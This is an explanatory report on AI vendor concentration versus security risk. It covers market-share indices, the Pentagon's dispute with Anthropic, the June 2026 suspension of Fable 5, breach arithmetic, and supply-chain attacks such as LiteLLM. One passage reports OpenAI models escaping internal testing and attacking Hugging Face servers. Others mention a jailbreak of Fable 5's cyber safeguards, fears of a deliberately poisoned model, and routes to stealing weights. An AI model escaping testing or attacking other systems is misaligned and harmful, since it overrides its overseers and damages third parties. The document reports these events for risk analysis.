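# Does reducing dependence on one AI vendor trade security risk for concentration risk?

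## The two risks and the market for frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and few of the organisations that use them could train one. Companies that train them are called developers. Everyone else gets access from a vendor, which may be the developer or another company, often a cloud provider, that hosts or resells the developer's models. The buyer sends documents, source code and questions to its vendor, and its staff and software come to rely on the responses.

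This arrangement carries both security risk and concentration risk. Security risk is the chance that a vendor, or someone who has broken into its systems, exposes, alters or misuses what the buyer entrusts to it. Concentration risk is the chance that one failure or decision harms many users at once because they depend on the same few suppliers.

Reducing either concentration risk or security risk can increase the other. A buyer with a single vendor can lose its service overnight through a technical fault, a bankruptcy or a dispute such as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Adding a second vendor makes the buyer less dependent, but then two companies hold its data and an intruder has two possible targets. Conversely, a government that considers a supplier unsafe can ban its products, which closes a route for spying or sabotage but leaves everyone under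 that government with fewer suppliers. Either tradeoff can be small, for example if the second vendor never sees sensitive data or nobody uses the banned supplier.

Security risk and concentration risk can each exist without the other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for insuring AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. It describes a flaw in Lilli, the AI platform that the consultancy McKinsey runs for its own staff. An autonomous agent exploited the flaw and within two hours could read and rewrite the platform's database, including the instructions that governed its AI. This was a serious security failure for more than 40,000 users, but other companies did not depend on the platform. By contrast, if a large developer shipped a faulty update that made its model get invoices wrong, thousands of companies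 would make the same mistake at once, without any break-in or data leak. Insurers worry about this case because the claims would all arrive together.

### One buyer, one country, the world

People often conflate three levels of concentration: one buyer's contracts, the supply available to one country, and the number of developers in the world. A remedy at one level may have no effect at another.

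Many buyers already have more than one vendor. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, tracked payments by American businesses that use the corporate spending platform Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the share that paid for any AI. At least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of the AI buyers, must therefore have diversified across the same two developers.

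If two developers each have half of a market and every buyer uses only one of them, a failure at either developer stops half the buyers completely. If every buyer instead splits its work evenly between the two, the same failure stops half of each buyer's work. Splitting the work is probably better, since each buyer can move its most urgent tasks to the vendor that is still working. But the market has two developers in both cases, and buyers can't create a third by changing their contracts.

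A contract is also weak evidence that a buyer could switch, because a company can keep a vendor under contract for years without building anything important on its products. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey of the platforms on which companies build their agents. Only 17 of the 45 companies that had Anthropic's platform called it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that had OpenAI's.

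For a country, the location of the developers is what matters. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) used data from the research organisation Epoch AI to count 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American organisations 68, and the rest of the world 17. The split depends on which models are counted. Of the 2024 models classed as "notable", for reasons such as high citation counts or large numbers of users, the United States produced 64.5% and China 24.2%. By either count, a country that distrusts both the United States and China has very few other models to buy.

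A ban on Chinese models would affect American companies mainly in their use of open-weight models, whose parameters are public so that buyers can run their own copies. 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese press account of a survey by the American investment firm Menlo Ventures, reports that Chinese models receive 89% of American enterprise spending on open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone receives 61%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American model, receives 7%. If Chinese models vanished and nothing replaced them, Llama would hold nearly two-thirds of the remaining market. New suppliers might well appear, but until they did, buyers that had chosen open-weight models to avoid the big American vendors would have few alternatives.

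The number of frontier AI developers changes slowly, in part because entry is expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

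### How to measure concentration

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the results:

HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If *n* firms are the same size, each has a share of 100/*n*, and the squares add up to 10,000/*n*. Three equal firms therefore score 3,333 and four score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by any score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, so a score of 1,150 is equivalent to about 8.7 equal firms. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market of three firms with shares of 80, 10 and 10 scores 6,600, which is equivalent to about 1.5 equal firms.

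The index can also be read in a way that is closer to the idea of risk. Divided by 10,000, it is the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of spending went to the same firm, and so, roughly, the chance that one firm's failure would affect both.

American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 firms of equal size. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500. Akimitsu notes that economists warn against inferring market power directly from the index, because a firm can win a large share simply by being better. That objection matters less for concentration risk, because the leading firm's failure disrupts the market just as widely whether or not it won its share on merit.

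### Why the measures disagree

Published figures for the AI market run from very fragmented to very concentrated. They mostly measure different things.

The lowest score is about 490, the score of a market with some 20 firms of equal size. It comes from counting the frontier models that each developer released in 2025. The count gives every model the same weight, however many people use it, so it is best read as a measure of how many organisations can make such models.

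Akimitsu also calculated an index of 1,149 from usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from many developers. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of usage there and every other provider had less than 16%. These figures measure actual use, but OpenRouter's customers are unusual. People who want to mix models have a reason to choose a routing service, while a large company may sign directly with a developer and not appear in the data. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity that month, whereas open models from all countries made up 19% of usage among American enterprises by September.

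Concentration looks much higher when measured by spending. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending (payments for models that a buyer's own software calls) rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Adding the squared shares gives an index of at least 2,770 for 2025 and at least 4,067 for 2026, equivalent to a drop from about three and a half equal-sized firms to about two and a half. The three developers' combined share of all enterprise spending on deploying AI, which includes applications from other companies, rose from 50% to 69% over the same period.

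Price explains much of the gap between usage and spending. 岳 reported that open models cost American enterprises about $0.13 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process), compared with $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open models' 19% of tokens should account for about 4% of spending, which matches the share Menlo Ventures found.

Menlo's numbers warrant caution because the firm invests in Anthropic, which comes out on top, and the estimates draw on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers, all of them American. *Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the rival investment firm a16z, puts OpenAI first instead, with about 56% of spending. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* explains that a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies.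 They expected OpenAI to keep 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google. Both surveys can be right about who leads only if their samples and definitions of spending account for the whole difference. Both show a highly concentrated market, since a single firm with 56% adds more than 3,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Trout and colleagues cite another estimate, that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Even if those three were equal in size, the index would be at least 2,130.

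| What the shares measure | Source | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer, 2025 | Akimitsu | about 490 | about 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Akimitsu | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | Marshall | at least 1,770 | at most 5.6 |
| Deployments, by model provider | Trout and colleagues | at least 2,130 | at most 4.7 |
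| Enterprise API spending, 2025 | Menlo Ventures | at least 2,770 | at most 3.6 |
| Enterprise model spending, large companies | a16z | at least 3,130 | at most 3.2 |
| Enterprise API spending, 2026 | Menlo Ventures | at least 4,067 | at most 2.5 |

*Where a source gives only the largest shares, the index is a minimum.*

Spending figures are probably the better guide to concentration risk, because they come closest to measuring how much work would stop if a developer failed tomorrow. But they are also biased, because they mostly describe a small group of very heavy users. In the Ramp data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The number of models released is relevant to how many other developers might take over the work, given time.

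These shares can change quickly. Google lost more than half of its API share in a year, by Menlo's figures. Yet on 30 November 2026 its models drew more spending than Anthropic's on OpenRouter for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). SpaceXAI, a newer rival, went from about 4% to 6.3% of Ramp's businesses in a single month. The market can stay concentrated even as its leaders change, which offers some reassurance to a buyer worried about prices but little to one worried about an outage.

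### Single points of failure

Bengio and colleagues argue that widely used AI models have become single points of failure, meaning parts whose breakdown stops everything that relies on them. A few models, most of them American or Chinese, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people. A fault in one model can spread to every application that uses it, and so to several sectors at once. Wide use also makes faults harder to prevent, because neither developers nor regulators can easily see all the uses of a model, let alone test them in advance. Repairing a model after release disrupts the services that already run on it.

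The argument describes a mechanism but does not estimate how often it will operate. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that there was little research on predicting or mitigating such failures, and that the risk was hard to assess without reliable methods. Wider adoption has since created more places where a failure could start.

The 2026 edition adds that models from separate developers may have the same weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Market shares do not reflect these shared weaknesses, so the number of equal firms in the table can overstate the effective number of suppliers, meaning how many fully independent ones would give the same protection.

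Developers also share suppliers, so two that rent from the same cloud can go offline at the same time, even if they compete. This risk exists even though the cloud market looks only moderately concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. Including the smaller firms, the concentration index is about 1,350, slightly below the 1,410 that Akimitsu reported from 2025 data.

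Further up the supply chain, developers have hardly any choice of supplier. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory and logic into an AI chip, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A failure at either company would take longer to affect users than a cloud outage, because chips already in data centres would keep running, but it would hold back every developer that needed new ones.

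## What happens when the only vendor stops

A buyer whose only AI vendor stops loses service at once, while a broken chip factory might not affect AI users for months. The damage depends on how much the buyer loses each day and how many days it needs to recover.

### Loss per day and switching time

Switching time is how long a buyer needs to move its work from one vendor to another. If a vendor stops for good and without warning, then:

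total loss = loss per day × switching time

A company that loses £10,000 for each day without AI and needs 60 days to switch vendors will lose £600,000 if its only vendor stops. Multiplying the daily loss by the days needed to switch measures dependence better than how much a buyer uses AI. A team that uses a chatbot all day but could open an account with a competitor in an hour barely depends on its vendor. A hospital with one small AI tool may depend on it heavily if a replacement would need a year of testing.

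The formula changes if service comes back or if the buyer has warning. Suppose that service returns after *T* days, that switching takes *S* days, and that the buyer starts switching *N* days before the stoppage. Then:

days lost = the smaller of *T* and *S* − *N* (or zero, if *N* is larger than *S*)

The same company would lose £180,000 in an 18-day stoppage without warning, but with 60 days' warning it would lose only the cost of the move.

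In practice, the loss per day usually falls over time because buyers move their most urgent work first. Buyers also rarely know how long a stoppage will last. A company that begins a 60-day migration on day one wastes much of its effort if service returns on day 18, but a company that waits because it wrongly expects a short stoppage loses more.

A second vendor shortens the switching time. A signed contract alone shortens it only a little, because the buyer must still connect its systems to the new model, test it and adapt its software. Many companies don't know how long this would take. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* advises those that run on American models to find out, and to plan for losing a particular model as well as a cloud service.

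### Five ways supply ends

A technical outage usually comes without warning and lasts hours rather than weeks. Business failure is slower and permanent. A vendor that runs out of money will often show signs of trouble first, and a buyer that notices them can start switching to another vendor.

A vendor may also forbid a use by contract or block it with safeguards, which generally ends supply for some tasks but not others. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

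Vendors also regularly retire old models and may alter existing ones. The new version may respond differently to the same instructions, so software that relied on the old behaviour can break even though the service never went down.

Finally, a government can order a vendor to stop supplying or a buyer to stop buying. Such an order can come without warning and lasts as long as officials or courts allow. Both major stoppages of 2026 began with such an order.

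### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using versions of Claude built for national security work in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings until early 2026.

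On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, a military software contractor, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the defence department's under secretary for research and engineering, saw a threat to the military's access. He worried that the software might go down, or that a guardrail might make it refuse a request, during the next operation. He raised this concern with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and recalled a "whoa moment" when the leadership saw how much it relied on one provider "without another alternative".

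The two sides were already negotiating terms. Since the autumn the department had wanted Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude, and on 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department held that no company should be able to veto lawful military operations.

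On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, later saw the threats as inconsistent because they implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and essential. But a buyer could believe both about a vendor it distrusts and relies on completely.

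Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from. This is compatible with Michael's alarm, because other vendors can be on the market without being ready on a classified network. The switching time is how long it takes to get one of them ready.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies already using them, like the Pentagon, got six months to phase them out. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and within days the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Claude within 180 days.

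Civilian agencies moved much faster. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it provides to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury removed it within about a week. The health department decided to disable Claude before telling staff to find out what depended on it and what might replace it. Ma reported on 7 March that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war on Iran.

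The same dispute left some agencies with hours to switch and gave the Pentagon about six months. Switching may have required more or less time than the 180-day deadline allowed. But the department evidently thought an immediate cutoff would be worse than several more months with a vendor it had called a national security risk.

The designation also affected companies outside the government. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that no statute authorized the order. Before Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Trade associations reported terminated contracts and disrupted work. One official's decision had disrupted many users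 at once, so concentration risk can arise without a technical fault.

Anthropic itself never cut off the Pentagon. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor if the two sides could not agree. The case is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to replace a vendor, but weak evidence of how likely a vendor is to stop supplying a customer.

### Eight new agreements

Michael had already begun looking for alternatives. By early March, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to do classified work, and the department was trying to add Google. The U.S. Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight suppliers for the department's classified networks by May: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All agreed to lawful operational use, and the department promised a design that would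 prevent lock-in to one vendor. The eight suppliers may not provide eight independent models, since several of them mainly sell cloud services or chips.

In Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, Michael says the department did not simply turn on another model in January because the protections on its classified systems make adding each new model a substantial integration project. An Oracle executive told Nextgov/FCW that officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers rather than one because the best model might change within six months.

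The department went from one supplier to agreements with eight in about four months. That is fast for military procurement, but installation and testing come after the agreements, so switching any particular task to another supplier could take much longer.

### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, which led to two cases. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first law, section 3252 of the defence procurement code. That law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The department remained free to choose another vendor by ordinary means.

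The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the ruling in detail. The majority held that the act covers any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. In the words of Judge Gregory Katsas, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it did not disagree with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law.

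Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The act lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, so she read the term as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Anthropic had not done this, because it had openly enforced restrictions that the government disliked. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a threat.

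Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's legal analysis, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The designation under the 2018 act stays in force unless the courts intervene.

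### Two readings of the dispute

The department's argument starts from a developer's control over its model. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to hallucinate on purpose. A vendor that objects to some lawful uses might have a motive to do this. Thayer (2026) defends the department similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over how the military may use it.

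Anthropic responds that it cannot switch Claude off. According to undisputed evidence before the district court, once a copy runs on the department's systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The copy also does not change by itself. Anthropic's bans on certain uses existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It had also stated its limits openly for months, which suggests it was not preparing sabotage.

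The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March Michael still claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The appeals court found this risk sufficient. The department could freeze its copy of Claude, but the technology improves so quickly that it would not want a system "trapped in amber", and each new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape how the model behaves.

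Judge Lin had also considered the worry about new versions. The department and its cloud providers test every new version before they use it, and many other suppliers could hide something in a software update. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The worry is reasonable, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but it also applies to all eight of the new suppliers.

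Separating open refusal from secret alteration makes the dispute easier to judge. When a vendor openly refuses a task, the buyer knows at once, and its loss depends on how quickly it can send the task elsewhere, so a second vendor is a good remedy. If a vendor secretly alters a model, the buyer may keep relying on it without noticing. A second vendor does not prevent that security risk, though comparing the two models' answers might help reveal the alteration.

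In January, Michael was mostly alarmed about refusals and outages, which the eight agreements directly addressed. The department could have signed all eight and kept Claude as a ninth option. Removing Claude made sense only if its presence was dangerous, for instance because it might fail at a bad moment inside contractors' systems. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took this possibility seriously, citing "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A tested fallback would also reduce that danger, but the majority did not require Hegseth to examine every contractor's use of Claude before ending its use entirely.

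### The suspension of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

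A restriction aimed at some users led Anthropic to disable both models for all its customers, including Americans. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of cleanly separating American users from everyone else. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company said the technique had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. Anthropic had an interest in restoring its product, but if its account was right, customers could have switched to a competitor's model for that kind of work the same evening.

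Access began returning on 1 July, after 18 full days. Anthropic's other models ran throughout, so most customers lost only the newest Claude's advantage over an older one. That advantage is probably small for drafting letters and larger for difficult programming or finding security flaws. An older model from the same vendor can be an excellent fallback because the contract, the connection and the staff training are already in place.

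On 26 June, before access returned, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest models. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* reports that about twenty government-cleared partners had exclusive access for twelve days. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The limit did less immediate damage than the suspension of Fable 5 because the public did not yet rely on the delayed models. But it showed foreign buyers that Washington could also restrict access to a second American vendor's models.

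### How customers and governments responded

The suspension gave companies a new compliance problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality controls for AI users. A company that can show which of its users are foreign nationals might keep service for the others next time, if its vendor can also separate them.

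American customers show little sign of having abandoned Anthropic. In October it still had more paying customers than OpenAI in the Ramp payments data. Those data do not show how many customers had added a backup, and they cover the customers with the least reason to fear an American export order.

Foreign governments had more reason to worry. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes alarm in Europe at limits the White House seemed able to impose at its sole discretion. According to Lumenova AI, the Financial Times reported in August that the British Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent estimate of the financial and security damage to the country if consumers and businesses lost access to frontier models. The business department was to finish it within weeks.

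Such an estimate depends heavily on the scenario. Losing one developer's two newest models for 18 days, with older ones still running, might cost Britain little. Losing every American model indefinitely would cost far more per day, and switching would take much longer because every organisation in the country would be looking for a replacement at once.

The security harm is harder to measure in pounds. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns that attackers and defenders of computer networks increasingly need frontier AI. If defenders lose access while attackers keep it, the harm could include successful attacks on power or water systems. The harm on a single day might then matter more than the daily average.

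Owning the computers is another possible safeguard, since even a data centre in Britain can depend on a decision made abroad. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* estimates that the country hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%.

### When a second vendor would help

In a technical outage, a second vendor helps only if the buyer can switch faster than the first vendor can repair the fault. A company that needs a week to move gets nothing from its second contract during a six-hour outage. To switch in time, it needs a connection to the second vendor that already works and tasks that it has tested on both models. If a cloud failure caused the outage, the second vendor must also not rely on the same cloud.

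When the obstacle is a vendor's terms of use, a second vendor with different terms solves the problem, as the Pentagon's new agreements did for the uses that Anthropic refused. If both vendors have the same restriction, the buyer gains nothing for that task. The health agency whose prompts were refused did not need another vendor, because it could get suitable access from the one it had.

A second vendor probably helps most reliably when the first goes out of business. Customers often have time to move, and the effort isn't wasted because the failed company is not coming back. The main difficulty is capacity, since a large developer's customers would all turn to the surviving vendors at once. Those with existing contracts and working connections with those vendors would have an advantage over those that applied after the collapse.

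A second vendor offers partial protection when the first withdraws or alters a model. The buyer can switch if the replacement model performs badly, but has to notice the change first. A buyer that runs its own fixed copy, as the Pentagon did, can test a new version before accepting it. Most customers use models on the vendor's computers and have less control over when the model changes.

The effect of a government order can depend on the buyer's country. On 12 June, an American company with a working OpenAI connection could have moved its work from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5. A British company could have done the same, but only because the order named one developer. If an order covered all American developers, a British buyer with five American vendors would lose all five. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several suppliers together.

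An editorial in The Economist recommended that countries prepare for losing their only AI vendor by building data centres and keeping "a credible ability to switch to open-weight models", according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*. No government can remotely recall an open-weight model that a buyer has already downloaded. But the buyer still needs computers to run it, and the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, so Britain's fallback from American AI could be a Chinese model running in a foreign-owned data centre.

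## When another vendor is another way in

A fallback vendor can take over a buyer's work only if it receives the data that the work involves, which it could then leak.

### Availability and confidentiality

With several vendors, a service stays available when people need it as long as any one of them works. But the data stays confidential only if every vendor that holds it stays secure, so each additional vendor with the data gives outsiders another possible way to read it.

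Suppose that each vendor is down 1% of the time and that their outages are unrelated. A buyer that can switch instantly among three vendors loses service only when all three are down at once, which happens one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). For breaches, let *s* be the chance that an intruder gets into a given vendor in a year. If breaches are also unrelated, the chance that all *n* vendors stay secure is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so:

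chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

When *s* is 2%, the yearly chance of at least one breach is 2% with one vendor, 5.9% with three and 14.9% with eight. The 2% is only an illustration, because real breach rates for AI vendors are hard to know.

The choice of vendors can matter more than their number. If a buyer adds a careless vendor with a 10% chance of a breach to an ordinary one with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one is breached is 11.8%, not far below that for eight ordinary vendors. With three careful vendors at 0.5% each, it is 1.5%, which is lower than for one ordinary vendor. Replacing an ordinary vendor with three careful ones therefore reduces the buyer's risk of both a breach and being cut off.

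Shared weaknesses change both calculations. If eight vendors had a single flaw in common and no others, an intruder would get into all of them or none, and the yearly chance of a breach would still be 2%. But if the vendors always failed together, none could serve as a backup for the others.

### How much each vendor holds

The formula counts breaches but leaves out how much an intruder gets from each one. A company that would lose £10 million if all its confidential data leaked could send everything to every vendor, or give each vendor a separate slice, for example contracts to one and source code to another.

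If every vendor holds everything, the first breach costs the full £10 million, so the expected yearly loss grows with the number of vendors. If three vendors each hold a third, each breach costs a third as much, but there are three vendors that could be breached. The expected yearly loss is 3 × 2% × £3.33 million, or £200,000, the same as with one vendor.

| Vendors | Chance of at least one breach | Expected yearly loss, shared data | Expected yearly loss, divided data | Loss from one breach, divided data |
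|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | £200,000 | £200,000 | £10 million |
| 3 | 5.9% | £588,000 | £200,000 | £3.33 million |
| 8 | 14.9% | £1,492,000 | £200,000 | £1.25 million |

*Each vendor has a 2% yearly breach chance, and a second leak of the same data costs nothing extra.*

Dividing the data among vendors is less attractive than it looks in the table. Breaches still happen more often than with one vendor, and each one brings fixed costs, such as an investigation and letters to customers. One vendor's share may also contain a password that gives access to the others. Dividing the data doesn't provide a backup by itself, because if the vendor with the contracts goes down, another can take over only after the company sends it the contracts.

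A company can instead keep a second vendor on standby and send it no real data until the first one fails. If it then uses the standby for 18 days, as long as the Fable 5 suspension lasted, and the vendor deletes all the data afterwards, the yearly chance of a damaging breach rises only from 2% to about 2.1%. The company still has to test the standby, but it can often do so with public or invented data.

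This calculation depends on the vendor deleting the data, which customers can rarely check. Some providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep a customer's prompts after responding to them. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reports that a number of providers were not keeping this promise, and that OpenRouter delisted 125 of the connections it had offered on those terms.

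### Suppliers behind the vendors

A buyer that counts only its AI vendors will underestimate *n*, because those vendors have suppliers too. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used its website for API customers. In November 2025, hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). They exported a dataset that may have included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. Mixpanel became aware of the attack on 9 November and shared the affected data with OpenAI on 25 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

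The hackers got no chats, prompts, passwords or access keys, probably because Mixpanel, an analytics company, had no need for them. The main danger was therefore that criminals would use the stolen names and addresses to write convincing fraudulent emails. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and expanded its security reviews of other suppliers. Still, a customer whose only AI vendor was OpenAI had details stored with a second company it may never have heard of.

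The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 was potentially much worse. LiteLLM is software that sends requests to many AI vendors through a single connection, so it is a natural choice for buyers that don't want to depend on one vendor. On 24 March an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

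The malicious code searched a computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. It ran automatically in one of the two versions, according to FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, since other AI tools install it as a component.

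LiteLLM suspects the attacker got in through Trivy, a program it used to scan its own software for security problems. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every key and password on their machines as stolen. Customers who ran its official packaged version were not affected because that package specified exact versions of its components instead of fetching the newest ones.

A routing tool needs access keys for every vendor it connects to. A buyer with eight vendors and one router could therefore lose all eight keys in a single theft, and a fault in the router could cut it off from all eight at once. A tool for reducing concentration risk can thus create a new common-cause failure. The danger continued after March. Nanos and colleagues list a LiteLLM supply-chain attack among the incidents of a few weeks in autumn 2026. They also list a breach at Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, which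 affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

The intruder can even be another developer's AI. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped internal testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where many developers share models. The models eventually ran code on 41 of its servers, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026).

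### Stealing the model itself

For the world as a whole, the model may be the most dangerous thing to lose. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that encode its abilities. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

Each developer is another place where a thief could steal weights. If five developers have models that could help with a serious attack, a thief needs to steal from only one of them, and the breach formula applies with *n* = 5. If only the leader's model is that capable, the other four add little risk until they catch up.

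The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, armed break-ins, exploiting suppliers' access and taking poorly guarded extra copies. It also defined five security levels according to which attackers each could probably stop. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and Level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5, which RAND considered impossible at the time, would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

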